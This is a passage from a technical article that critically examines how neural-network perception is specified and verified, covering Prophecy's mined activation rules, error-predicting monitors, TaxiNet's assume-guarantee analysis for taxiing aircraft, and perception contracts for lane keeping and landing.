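The proof for the digit 5 is also less impressive than it looks. The rule applies to the network's last layer, which has one neuron for each digit, and the digit with the highest value is the network's answer. The rule requires the value for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and sets upper limits of 1,778.3 or less for every other digit except 9, so the value for 5 must be higher than those eight. Marabou only had to prove that it is also higher than the value for 9, which has a limit of 2,664. The 2019 paper had warned that a rule from a layer too close to the output is uninteresting.

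The rule for the digit 2 comes from the layer before and reveals more about how the network works. Marabou proved that the network does not classify the pictures covered by the rule as any digit from 4 to 9, but ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3. The whole process took 20 minutes. In the test, the rule failed for about one in 19 of the pictures that met its condition. If the network read one of these pictures as a 3, and the picture lay within the limits, it would be a counterexample to what Marabou was trying to prove. If the network read a 7 as a 2, no proof that "the network answers 2" could have revealed the mistake. The published figures do not separate these two kinds of failure.

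Prophecy can also produce a guarantee of a wrong output. In 2019 the team took a picture of a 1 that a network had misclassified as a 2, and calculated a range for each pixel. As long as every pixel stays within its range, the network always classifies the picture as a 2. The team knew this was an error because the picture had a label. They suggest using such ranges to generate more misclassified pictures, so that developers can find the cause and retrain the network.

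### Why correctness cannot be a postcondition for a verifier

Let F(x) be the network's answer for an input x, and let y(x) be the right answer. The network's answer is correct when F(x) = y(x). The verifier has a formula for F but not for y, as with the lane detector in the first section.

The tool paper runs into this problem in an example about aircraft wings. A network estimates how loud a wing section is from five measurements, including its angle and the speed of the air. Gopinath and colleagues define an estimate as correct if

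|F(x) − y(x)| < 0.192,

where 0.192 is the network's average error. Prophecy can mine rules for this postcondition, because the training data contain the right answers. But to prove such a rule, they explain, one would need the right answer for every possible input it covers, "which is not available". They therefore give Marabou a different postcondition:

min − 0.192 < F(x) < max + 0.192,

where min and max are the lowest and highest outputs among the training inputs that follow the rule.

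This requires only that the estimate be within the usual range. Suppose the outputs under some rule run from 1 to 3. A network that always returned 2 would satisfy the new postcondition, even for a wing section whose true value is 3. Its error there would be 1, more than five times the permitted 0.192.

### Cars and trucks: the CLIP experiment

Testing can still show whether a rule about correctness is any good. The most ambitious test in the tool paper uses CLIP, a large OpenAI model that matches images with captions. CLIP can classify an image by choosing between captions such as "car" and "truck", and it was right on 98.1 per cent of 5,173 images of cars and trucks. Gopinath and colleagues took the 97 images it got wrong and 400 that it got right, and recorded 263,168 activations for each image. They then mined one rule for correct answers and one for incorrect ones.

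The rule for correct answers has six conditions. Its precision was 100 per cent in training and 66.99 per cent in testing. Whether 66.99 per cent is good depends on how many of the test images CLIP got right. The paper does not give this number directly, but simple arithmetic recovers it. The test recalls of the two rules, 69.00 and 8.16 per cent, correspond to 69 out of 100 correct answers and 4 out of 49 incorrect ones. The two precisions fit these counts exactly, as 69 out of 103 and 4 out of 11. The paper also reports what share of the test images certain other rules cover, and those percentages fit a total of 149. The results for the rule about correct answers are therefore:

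| | CLIP right | CLIP wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image follows the rule | 69 | 34 | 103 |
| Image does not follow it | 31 | 15 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 49 | 149 |

CLIP was right on 100 of the 149 images (67.1 per cent) and on 67.0 per cent of the 103 images that followed the rule for correct answers. The rule therefore did no better than picking images at random. CLIP was wrong on 4 of the 11 images that followed the rule for incorrect answers, hardly more than the between 3 and 4 errors expected by chance.

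In a second attempt, the team mined separate rules for cars and trucks. The rule for correctly classified cars was right for 26 of 44 images, or 59 per cent, while such cars made up only a third of the test images. But a rule that picked out all cars, without any information about CLIP's errors, would have been right for 50 of 71, or 70 per cent. The result for trucks was similar.

The test does not support the paper's conclusion that the rules "show potential in capturing the logic that impacts VLM behavior" (a VLM is a vision-language model, such as CLIP). This is probably because each image has 263,168 activations and there were only about 350 training images, so a decision tree can easily find a few neurons that happen to separate the right answers from the wrong ones. However, the test is small and could have missed a weak relationship.

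The example also shows why a precision figure needs a base rate for comparison. On the original mix of images, the same rule would have had a precision of about 98 per cent, because CLIP is right that often anyway.

### Predicting errors during operation

A rule that predicts errors would be useful as a runtime monitor, and the rule for misclassified digits suggests that such rules are possible. Its precision was 80 per cent, which is far above chance because digit networks rarely make mistakes, but it found only 30 per cent of the errors.

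Pinconschi, Abreu and two of Prophecy's developers, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, tested the idea more thoroughly in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2024). They trained one decision tree for each of several layers to predict whether the network's answer was correct, then let the trees vote, counting a tie as a warning. They compared this with SelfChecker, which measures how similar an input's activations are to those of the training inputs in each class. SelfChecker raises an alarm if most of the layers it uses indicate a different class from the one the network chose.

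For small photographs, they used a network that classified 80 per cent of the test pictures correctly. The last column shows the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random ones:

| Monitor | Errors caught | False alarms on correct answers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophecy | 4.9% | 2.3% | 0.06 |
| Prophecy, balanced training data | 74.0% | 17.9% | 0.50 |
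| SelfChecker | 63.6% | 2.6% | 0.69 |

(The study also covers a third tool, DeepInfer, but its results for these photographs imply 4,401 errors, when the network made 1,955.)

Prophecy did badly at first because the network made few errors on its training data, which gave the trees few errors to learn from. When Pinconschi and colleagues gave it a balanced mix of right and wrong answers, it caught far more errors, but about half of its alarms were false. On 29 small networks for data such as credit records and house prices, Prophecy's average correlation was 0.31, close to SelfChecker's 0.33.

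False alarms would be a greater problem with a more accurate network. If a network were wrong 2 per cent of the time and the rates for balanced data stayed the same, about 12 of every 13 alarms would be false.

Unlike a rule about the network's answer, a monitor of this kind can catch an error that the network makes consistently. If the training data include labelled pictures of pedestrians under umbrellas, and the network misses them all, the tree may find activations that go with the mistake. The monitor could then give a warning when the same activations occur on the road. But somebody has to label such pictures first, and the warning only predicts an error without proving that there is one. Pinconschi and colleagues add that monitors like these work mainly on inputs similar to the training data.

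### Rules about what the picture shows

In 2023 Gopinath and other researchers used Prophecy's approach with postconditions that refer directly to the scene, such as "there is a pedestrian", and called this feature-guided analysis. People mark which features each picture contains, and the method then uses a decision tree to look for activations that go with each feature. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026) gives an example for a network that recognizes digits: if neuron 31 in the first layer is at most 4.32 and neuron 45 is at most 1.94, the picture shows a 1.

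Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, reprint the 2023 results for an object detector for self-driving cars, based on 4,000 pictures:

| Feature | Conditions in the rule | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 25 | 70% | 35% |
| Pedestrian absent | 14 | 77% | 22% |
| Vehicle present | 20 | 91% | 59% |
| Vehicle absent | 11 | 69% | 31% |

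The share of pictures with a pedestrian is not given, but the rules for a pedestrian being present and absent cannot both be at chance level, because their precisions would then add up to 100 per cent. They add up to 147 per cent, and those for vehicles to 160, so the activations contain information about what is in the picture. Results for an aircraft-taxiing network varied more. The rule for "centre line present" was right for 93 per cent of the test pictures that satisfied it, but the rule for the aircraft being on the line was right for only 13.5 per cent.

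Formica and colleagues tried to replicate the study but could not obtain the code or the two networks. They wrote their own version and applied it to the handwritten digits in MNIST and to microscope images of three types of lymphoma. The average test precision was above 99 per cent for both, and recall was 60 per cent for the digits and 46 per cent for the lymphomas.

These tasks are easier than finding pedestrians. Most of the features are the classes that the network was trained to recognise, or combinations of them, so a rule only has to agree with a network that is nearly always right. Before training the tree, the team also removed pictures that the network had misclassified. The lymphoma images had labels, but the small patches cut from them did not, so the team kept only the patches that an existing network classified with a score above 95 per cent. This left out the difficult cases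 and means that the high precision for lymphoma partly measures agreement between networks.

The pedestrian rule comes closest to what the engineer in the first section needed, a checkable condition that means "there is a pedestrian in the picture". She could make it a precondition and use a verifier to prove that the detector reports a pedestrian whenever the rule applies. Based on the 2023 figures, the proof would not cover 65 per cent of the pictures with pedestrians, and 30 per cent of the test pictures it did cover would contain no pedestrian.

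## Requirements derived backwards from safe taxiing

Engineers can also derive a specification by starting from what must never happen to the vehicle and calculating which perception errors would cause it. The main example is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps keep an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. It has 24 layers and takes a colour picture of 360 by 200 pixels from a camera on the aircraft. It estimates the offset, which is the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading, which is the angle between the aircraft and the centreline in degrees. A controller steers by these estimates, and the aircraft's movement changes the next picture, so the system runs in a closed loop.

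Boeing supplied two system-level safety properties. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline, because otherwise it leaves the taxiway. It must also never point more than 35 degrees away from the line, because it would then be difficult to manoeuvre. If d is the true offset and h the true heading, then

for all times t, |d(t)| ≤ 8 and |h(t)| ≤ 35.

This is a requirement on the aircraft, and it does not say how far the network's estimates may be from the truth.

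### Splitting the proof at the network's output

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a way to prove something about a system by proving separate things about its parts. Pasareanu, in *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, traces it to work by Jones in 1983 and Pnueli in 1985. For taxiing, let M₁ be the controller together with the aircraft's motion, and M₂ the camera together with the network. A condition A on the network's estimates connects them:

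- If the estimates satisfy A, M₁ keeps the aircraft within the limits.
- M₂ always produces estimates that satisfy A.
- Therefore M₁ and M₂ together keep the aircraft within the limits.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculates a suitable A from M₁ and the two limits, without using the network. This A is the weakest assumption, meaning the least restrictive condition on perception under which the rest of the system is safe. A network keeps the aircraft within the limits if and only if it satisfies A.

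### Calculating the weakest assumption

The calculation needs a model of M₁ with a limited number of states. In their simplest version, Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the taxiway into three strips, each about 5.3 metres wide, and the headings into three ranges of about 23 degrees. The centre strip extends 2.7 metres to either side of the line, and "straight" means within about 11.7 degrees of its direction. The controller has three commands and chooses between them by the estimate:

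| Estimated position | Pointing left | Pointing straight | Pointing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left strip | turn right | turn right | go straight |
| Centre strip | turn right | go straight | turn left |
| Right strip | go straight | turn left | turn left |

A turn changes the aircraft's heading by one range. If the aircraft points left or right after the command, it also moves one strip to that side.

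With perfect estimates, this model never breaks either limit. Checking that first is useful, because any violation would be a fault in the controller. Păsăreanu and colleagues then let the network report anything at all, wherever the aircraft really is, and apply a modified version of an algorithm that Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer published in 2002 for ordinary software:

1. Add an error state to the model, which the aircraft enters when it breaks either limit.
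2. Work backwards from the error state. If the aircraft can get from some state to the error before the network reports another estimate, that state also counts as an error, because perception can no longer prevent it.
3. Merge the states that the same sequence of positions and estimates can lead to. If one of them is an error, the whole group is.
4. Allow anything after a sequence that the controller and aircraft can never produce, since it makes no difference to safety.
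5. Delete the error state and every step that leads to it.

What remains is a diagram of all the sequences that are certain to keep the aircraft safe.

### One derived rule in full

From the steps that lead to the error, a second algorithm produces rules about single pictures. Suppose that the aircraft is in the right strip and points right. If it goes straight, it leaves the taxiway. If it turns right, it exceeds 35 degrees. Only a left turn is safe, and the controller turns left for exactly three of the nine possible estimates. With d′ and h′ for the estimated offset and heading, the rule is

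if 2.7 ≤ d < 8 and 11.66 < h ≤ 35, then

- −2.7 ≤ d′ ≤ 2.7 and 11.66 < h′ ≤ 35, or
- 2.7 ≤ d′ < 8 and −11.67 ≤ h′ ≤ 11.66, or
- 2.7 ≤ d′ < 8 and 11.66 < h′ ≤ 35.

Only the last line is correct. The other two place the aircraft in the wrong strip or the wrong range of headings, but they are harmless because the controller commands the same left turn.

An acceptable estimate can be far from the truth. If the aircraft is 7 metres right of the centreline and points 30 degrees to the right, an estimate that it is on the centreline and points 12 degrees to the right is acceptable. But if the true values are 2.8 metres and 12 degrees, an estimate of 2.6 metres and 11.5 degrees breaks the rule, because the controller then goes straight. A limit on the size of the error, such as the lane detector's |s′ − s| ≤ r in the first section, could not accept the first estimate and reject the second.

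The model can reach seven combinations of strip and heading, and six of them have a rule. The rule for the left strip mirrors the one above. In four other combinations, only one command is dangerous, so six of the nine estimates are acceptable. The seventh combination, in which the aircraft is in the centre strip and points straight, has no rule because no single estimate can cause an immediate violation.

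Like the lane detector's requirement, these rules refer to the true position, so engineers can test whether the network satisfies them but cannot prove it with a network verifier. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that Boeing uses the rules to help work out requirements for the network. They also suggest using the rules in training, since a network that does not have to be exactly right has more freedom to learn.

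They also publish error rates for one version of TaxiNet, measured on 11,108 of Boeing's pictures. If errors in offset and heading are independent, as their model assumes, the rates imply the following:

| True situation | Exactly right | Rule satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Right strip, pointing right | 31% | 74% |
| Left strip, pointing left | 31% | 97% |

The network would score equally poorly on an accuracy test in both situations, but it is much less safe on the right, where about one estimate in four leads to a dangerous command. On the left, it nearly always recognises the heading, and the controller then turns right whether the network reports the left strip or the centre.

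The rules come from the taxiway's width, the aircraft's motion and the controller, so unlike mined activation patterns, they do not inherit the network's mistakes. If TaxiNet misread every picture taken with the aircraft in the right strip and pointing right, and the controller therefore went straight, the network's output for every such test picture with a recorded position would break the rule.

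### A monitor built from the assumption

The remaining step is to prove that the camera and network satisfy the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues call this infeasible, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and the changing surroundings precisely. The 2026 paper *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* describes how to join a proof about a network to a proof about the system around it. The paper names only one earlier attempt to verify a physical system that includes a neural network in this way.

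In place of the proof, Păsăreanu and colleagues propose a runtime monitor that follows the network's estimates and stops the automatic taxiing, or hands control to the pilot, as soon as the estimates break the assumption. The true position is unknown during operation, so they calculate a second version of the assumption that refers only to the estimates. It is small even when they divide the taxiway more finely:

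| Strips | States in controller and aircraft model | States in assumption | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 |

The number of headings stays at three throughout, so the finest model has 303 combinations of strip and heading.

To test the monitor, Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and network with the measured error rates and ran the model checker PRISM, which calculates the probability of events in such models. They confirmed that the monitored aircraft never breaks the two limits. But for both versions of the network they tried, the probability of an alarm approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate version. For the three-strip model, the published error rates imply an alarm within two pictures in about 8 per cent of runs, and within ten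 pictures in about half. In slides, Păsăreanu describes the monitor as safe but adds that it "prevents the system to operate".

This is partly because the network often gets the heading wrong. A network that output the exact strip and heading every time would never set off the alarm.

### What the monitor takes on trust

The monitor does not need the true position because the model is completely predictable: the aircraft always starts in the centre strip pointing straight, and each command has exactly one result. The aircraft's position can therefore be worked out from the estimates, which determine the commands. The seven states of the smallest monitor correspond to the seven situations that the model can reach. If the model were accurate enough to track the real aircraft this way, the controller could use it to steer without a camera.

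A network that ignores the camera and always outputs "centre strip, pointing straight" satisfies the weakest assumption. The controller always steers straight, the modelled aircraft stays in the centre strip forever, and the monitor never raises an alarm. Păsăreanu and colleagues mention this behaviour as an example of a safe sequence.

On a real taxiway it would not be safe. The model counts an aircraft 2 metres to the right of the line and pointing 10 degrees to the right as centred and straight. If the aircraft kept that heading, it would reach the 8-metre limit after about 35 metres. The proof is correct for the model, but the model leaves out the gradual drift that the camera is there to detect.

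This network would fail the rules about single pictures. They are stricter than the weakest assumption because they require a suitable estimate in every situation, including situations the aircraft would never reach with this network. When the aircraft is in the right strip and points right, "centre strip, pointing straight" is not an acceptable estimate. The six simple rules are therefore better for testing than the weakest assumption they come from.

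A more realistic model might include wind that can push the aircraft into the next strip. The estimates would then no longer determine its position, so a monitor without another sensor would have to be more cautious. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that in some systems no condition on the estimates alone can guarantee safety, in which case the calculated assumption permits nothing.

More recent studies model the aircraft's motion in finer detail. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses continuous equations of motion for a taxiing aircraft and assumes the worst perception error within a given bound. The error distribution comes from simulated runway images, so the result holds only if errors in operation stay within that bound. Contracts that other teams fit to data have the same limitation. *Stochastic World Models for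 Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also treats position and heading as continuous, in steps of 0.05 seconds over 16 seconds, but for the smaller network TinyTaxiNet.

Other monitors intervene instead of stopping. *GUARDIAN* (2026) calculates the positions the aircraft might occupy, given the picture and possible tampering with it, and corrects the steering if necessary. In one simulated run with manipulated pictures of 8 by 16 pixels, it kept the aircraft on the runway and took about 0.03 seconds per step. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies a similar idea to a model with 15 combinations of position and heading, and trains a new network for it on simulated pictures.

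### Calculating the probability of leaving the taxiway

The weakest assumption allows for a network that could report anything. An engineer may prefer to know how likely the aircraft is to break the limits with the network she has. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculate this by replacing the camera and network with a table of probabilities. They run TaxiNet on the 11,108 pictures and count how often it reports each heading:

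| True heading | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 |

If C(s, s′) is the number of pictures with true state s and reported state s′, the probability of reporting s′ in state s is

α(s, s′) = C(s, s′) / Σ_k C(s, k).

For an aircraft pointing straight, the probability of a correct report is 4,748 / 7,035, or 67.5 per cent. A similar table for the offset has five strips. Combining both tables with a model of the controller and aircraft lets PRISM follow every possible sequence of reports and add up the probabilities of those that end outside the limits. This takes less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps, and would take no longer for a larger network, because the tables would be the same size.

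TaxiNet classified the strip correctly for 62 per cent of the pictures and the heading range correctly for 70 per cent. It has a clear bias to the left. It classified 96 per cent of left headings correctly but only 52 per cent of right ones, and it misclassified 30 per cent of straight headings as left. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may be the cause. They also state that the network never mistakes one side of the centreline for the other, but their table lists eight pictures in which it did.

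When they used Prophecy's rules for errors to reject 1,983 of the pictures, the accuracies rose to 66 and 76 per cent, and the calculated risk fell. Because the probabilities are estimates from a limited number of pictures, they also tried to calculate confidence intervals, but could not get beyond four steps within two hours.

The analysis shows what a consistent error would do to the aircraft. But it relies on the pictures being representative and on each new picture being drawn independently from the same distribution. Consecutive pictures from one aircraft share the same weather, light and stretch of taxiway, so the network is likely to repeat a mistake.

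### Bright and dark pictures

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of this assumption by dividing Boeing's pictures by lighting. TaxiNet's accuracy for heading was 91.25 per cent in bright pictures and 53.87 per cent in dark ones. When the aircraft was in the centre strip and pointing straight, TaxiNet classified 499 of the dark pictures correctly and 621 as "centre, pointing left". In that situation, the controller therefore turns right in the dark more often than it goes straight.

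Watson and colleagues made a separate table of probabilities for each kind of lighting and calculated the risk over two periods of 20 steps. The aircraft starts in the centre strip pointing straight with a probability of at least 90 per cent, and the other 10 per cent may fall on the worst starting position:

| Lighting in the two periods | Greatest probability of breaking a limit |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
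| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Bright and dark pictures pooled | 30.7% |

A single table of probabilities would give the pooled figure, which is calculated as if the lighting could change at random with every picture. An airport that relied on it would overestimate the risk in daylight by a factor of ten and greatly underestimate it at night.

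Much of the 3 per cent risk in bright light comes from the poor starting positions. Watson and colleagues put the risk at 21.5 per cent for an aircraft that probably starts at the far right. At least one starting position must be that risky, so the 10 per cent of starts that are poor can contribute 2.15 percentage points or more. This leaves a risk of at most about 1 per cent for an aircraft that starts in the centre strip pointing straight. The same calculation for two dark periods still gives a risk of at least 50 per cent.

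These numbers do not predict how a Boeing aircraft would behave. Watson and colleagues use a coarse model with five strips and three headings, much like the earlier ones, and advise readers to take the high probabilities "with a grain of salt". The comparison between bright and dark is more reliable than either figure because both use the same model of the aircraft and controller.

An operator rarely knows in advance how long the taxiing will take or when the light will change. Watson and colleagues therefore look for a condition on the aircraft's likely position that limits the risk in one period to ε and holds again at the end of it, provided the aircraft has stayed within the limits. Over k periods, the risk is then at most

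1 − (1 − ε)^k.

For bright light, they find such a condition with ε = 0.01, which limits the risk over ten periods to about 10 per cent. For bright and dark periods in any order, they use ε = 0.306, which raises the limit to 84 per cent after only five periods. The true risk may be lower, because these figures are upper bounds.

Lighting was easy to separate because an engineer can think of it beforehand and sort the pictures by it. For conditions that nobody has listed, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose measuring whether an existing model still applies. They replace each probability in the model with a range that allows for limited data, and calculate β, the greatest risk that any system within these ranges could have. They then use data from the new surroundings to estimate the probability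 that the system there falls within the same ranges. If this probability is 95 per cent, they can be 95 per cent confident that the risk in the new surroundings is at most β.

Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that has to gain momentum to climb a hill, where it reliably distinguished familiar surroundings from altered ones. They have not applied it to taxiing, which would require recording the true positions and the network's estimates at the new airport before relying on the calculated risk there.

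## Perception contracts for lane keeping and landing

The weakest assumption for taxiing takes no account of the errors TaxiNet makes. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign also uses the network's errors. The group assumes the vehicle would be safe with perfect perception and works out how much error the controller tolerates in each state. It then looks for a bound, which it calls a perception contract, that the network's estimates usually meet and that still keeps the vehicle safe. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) compares this to driving with an inaccurate speedometer. A driver who knows the speedometer is never wrong by more than 5 mph can avoid speeding by keeping its reading 5 mph below the limit.

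Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, give a formal definition. Let x be the true state of the vehicle, e the conditions around it, such as the light, and o(x, e) the estimate that the camera and network produce. A contract M gives each state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates, and it must meet two conditions:

- Conformance: for all x and e in the ranges considered, o(x, e) is in M(x).
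- Correctness: if perception may return any estimate in M(x) whenever the vehicle is in state x, the vehicle still meets its safety requirement.

If correctness and conformance both hold, the vehicle is safe. Correctness depends only on M, the controller and the vehicle's motion, so engineers can prove it with established methods. Conformance depends on the true state, as does the lane detector's limit |s′ − s| ≤ r, so engineers can only test it. That limit is the simplest contract, but Mitra and colleagues consider a single limit for all states too restrictive when the surroundings vary.

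### A contract in one dimension

Suppose that a car is d metres to the right of the centre of its lane and its network estimates the offset as d′. At each step, the controller moves the car back by half the estimate:

d_next = d − d′/2.

With perfect estimates, the offset halves each time. The safety requirement is that the car never moves further from the centre, or |d_next| ≤ |d|. For d = 1, this means −1 ≤ 1 − d′/2 ≤ 1, so any estimate from 0 to 4 metres is safe. For any positive d, an estimate d′ is safe if 0 ≤ d′ ≤ 4d.

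Now suppose that, on a set of sample images, the network reports 60 per cent of the true offset on average. An engineer centres the permitted set on 0.6d and widens it equally on both sides until it reaches the nearest unsafe estimate, just below 0. The contract is then

|d′ − 0.6d| ≤ 0.6d, or 0 ≤ d′ ≤ 1.2d.

If 970 of 1,000 test estimates fall in this range, the measured conformance is 97 per cent.

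The contract allows for the network's tendency to underestimate the offset, because the car still returns to the centre, only more slowly. If the network's average estimate were only 30 per cent of the true offset, the contract would shrink to 0 ≤ d′ ≤ 0.6d, and a perfectly accurate estimate would violate it. If the network usually estimated −0.2d, which is on the wrong side of the centre, the middle of the set of allowed estimates would be unsafe, and no contract of this form would exist.

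Very close to the centre, the contract is too strict for any camera to meet. At d = 0.01, it permits only estimates from 0 to 1.2 centimetres. The engineer can relax the requirement there, for example to |d_next| ≤ max(|d|, 0.5). Every estimate from −0.98 to 1.02 metres is then safe.

### Lane keeping and the farm robot

In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues (2021) built contracts like this for a simulated electric car. A network called LaneNet estimates the car's offset and heading from camera images. The team divided the possible offsets and headings into up to 160 regions and used at least 300 images for each, showing three types of road by day and at dawn. The worst state in each region determines that region's single radius. A checker for C programs then confirmed that the controller's code meets the requirement with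 the contract in place of the camera and network.

In several of the 160 regions, more than 90 per cent of the estimates met the contract, but few did in a diagonal band of other regions. The requirement was that a combined measure of offset and heading error never increase. This measure is zero when the car is centred and straight, but also when it is off-centre and pointing back towards the centre at a certain angle. When the measure is zero, almost any wrong estimate increases it. The band moved to the centre of the lane when the team measured only the offset, so the low conformance in the diagonal band came mainly from the requirement rather than from LaneNet.

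The second system, a farm robot that steers between rows of corn or tobacco, showed much the same pattern. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading conformance as the probability that a vehicle is safe, because they sampled positions and conditions evenly, but some are much more common than others in actual use.

*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) uses decision trees instead of sets defined by a centre and radius. The tool first labels each sampled estimate as safe if the controller would still meet the requirement when acting on that estimate, and as unsafe otherwise. It then trains a tree to separate the safe estimates from the unsafe ones, and a solver looks for an unsafe estimate that the tree accepts. If the solver finds one, the tool adds it to the unsafe examples and trains a new tree.

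The team used 24,144 simulated images for the car and 7,733 for the robot. With a relaxed requirement and a speed between 2.5 and 3 metres per second, the tool found a contract for each of the car's 40 regions. In 30 regions, every sampled estimate was safe. In the other ten, the contract covers only the safe estimates and excludes errors that could make the car break the requirement. For instance, LaneNet often fails when the car is near the edge of the road and the camera points away from the lane, and the controller then steers the car off the road.

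Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such contracts by looking at thousands of errors. One of theirs applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre and points 6 to 9 degrees back towards it. Let a be the error in the offset, in metres, and b the error in the heading, in radians. Both are positive if they make the controller steer too weakly towards the centre. The main branch of the tree is

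if a + b < 0.163, then b < 0.132.

The heading error may therefore be at most about 7.6 degrees in the dangerous direction, although another branch allows larger errors in some positions. There is no limit in the other direction. LaneNet could report that the car is five metres left of the centre when it is only one metre away, and the contract would accept this because the controller would steer harder towards the centre.

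A contract can also reject an estimate that does no harm at the time. In one image, the car is in the rightmost of three lanes, but LaneNet detects only two and places the car in the left one, so the controller does not steer to the right as it should. The car still meets the requirement at low speed but would break it at a higher one. The contract has to be safe at all the speeds considered, so it rejects the estimate.

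On 800 new simulated drives, one set of contracts for the relaxed requirement classified 99.9 per cent of the estimates correctly in regions where all the training estimates had been safe, and 88.6 per cent in the others. A monitor that accepted every estimate would probably do nearly as well in the first group of regions, so the 99.9 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks. Because the solver used in the proofs works with rounded numbers, it sometimes returned only false counterexamples. In those cases the team counted the contract as safe, although they acknowledge that this is not strictly a proof.

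### Finding safe light for a landing

Li and colleagues applied the idea to a simulated aircraft approaching a runway from 2.3 kilometres away. A network finds certain points on the runway in each camera image, and a geometric algorithm calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The aircraft must stay within a series of shrinking boxes or break off the landing.

In this study, the algorithm derives both the centre and the size of the permitted set from the images, choosing the size so that about nine in ten estimates fall inside it. It then calculates everywhere the aircraft could go under this contract. If some of those positions are outside the boxes, it divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes lighting conditions in which the estimates are poor, and fits a new contract.

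After 12 rounds, the algorithm had produced a contract that kept the aircraft within the boxes in the remaining conditions. Of about 40,000 sampled estimates, 92.4 per cent met the contract. The algorithm had removed most of the very dim and very bright conditions. It had also removed a region where the general light was close to normal but the sun was 14 to 23 degrees from the runway's direction, where glare hid the points that the network detects. With the sun at the same angle but much dimmer general light, the system worked because the sun made up for the missing light. An engineer who varied the two factors separately could easily have missed this interaction.

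All 30 simulated landings in the permitted conditions were safe, while eight of ten in the excluded conditions failed. For another group of starting positions, the algorithm reported that the aircraft would break the requirement, and the aircraft did so in all 30 simulations. A racing drone tested in fog and dim light completed all 20 runs safely in the permitted conditions but failed in 19 of 20 outside them.

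In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) extend the method to prove that the vehicle converges on its intended path as well as staying within limits. They tested the extension on landing, using rendered images and pictures from Google Earth. In early 2024, Nautilus reported that Boeing planned to use the group's methods on an experimental aircraft later that year, and that the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing them for landing a drone on an aircraft carrier.

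### Which parts come from the images

The three methods divide the work differently between the images and the safety requirement:

| Study | The images determine | The requirement determines | When they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsieh and colleagues | centre of the permitted set | size of the set | fewer estimates meet the contract |
| Astorga and colleagues | estimates to include | estimates to exclude | the contract leaves out the unsafe estimates |
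| Li and colleagues | centre and size of the set | conditions in which the contract applies | the range of conditions shrinks |

Only the second column is mined. An activation pattern can include any error that the network makes consistently, but a perception contract can include an error only if the vehicle remains safe despite it. If the vehicle does not remain safe, the error shows up in the true positions, as it did at the edge of the road.

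Removing difficult lighting also resembles lowering δ until the proof of an activation pattern succeeds, because both exclude inputs that the network gets wrong from the specification. But an airport can measure light and sun angle before it allows a landing, whereas an engineer can't tell from a list of neurons which images the pattern excludes.

People still supply the safety requirement, the model of the vehicle, the conditions to vary and the quantities to estimate. A contract for offset and heading does not cover a pedestrian in the lane. Boeing's Dragos Margineantu told Nautilus that landing involves aligning the aircraft with the runway and making sure the runway is clear. The contract by Li and colleagues covers only the alignment.

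### A thousand estimates in every landing

The landing theorem guarantees safety only if every estimate meets the contract. In the 30 landings, 29,590 of about 30,000 estimates met it. The other 410 or so average about 14 per landing, so the theorem does not guarantee that a typical landing is safe. All 30 aircraft still landed safely, and only one left the region that the algorithm had calculated, presumably because a brief error has little effect before the next estimate corrects it.

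The main evidence that the actual perception system lands the aircraft safely is therefore the 30 simulations. At 95 per cent confidence, 30 successes in 30 runs are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10 per cent. If each landing involves 1,000 estimates and errors are independent, no more than about one estimate in 20,000 can break the contract for the theorem to cover 95 per cent of landings. Showing this would take about 60,000 test estimates without a violation.

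Li and colleagues do give a statistical guarantee for the conformance itself, using the same formula as AutoSpec. They aimed for a margin of one percentage point and a risk of 0.1 per cent, which requires about 34,500 samples. Their guarantee has the same weakness as AutoSpec's, because the algorithm measures conformance on the same samples it used to fit the contract. With so many samples the effect is probably small, and conformance was higher, at 98.6 per cent, on the 30 landings, which were new data.

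Mitra's team proved that the simulated vehicles are safe if the contracts hold. Nautilus's statement that the team "managed to prove the safety" of lane tracking and aircraft landing leaves out this condition. In the same article, Mitra describes a separate "statistical guarantee" of whether, and to what degree, a network meets its bounds.

### What rain and fog change

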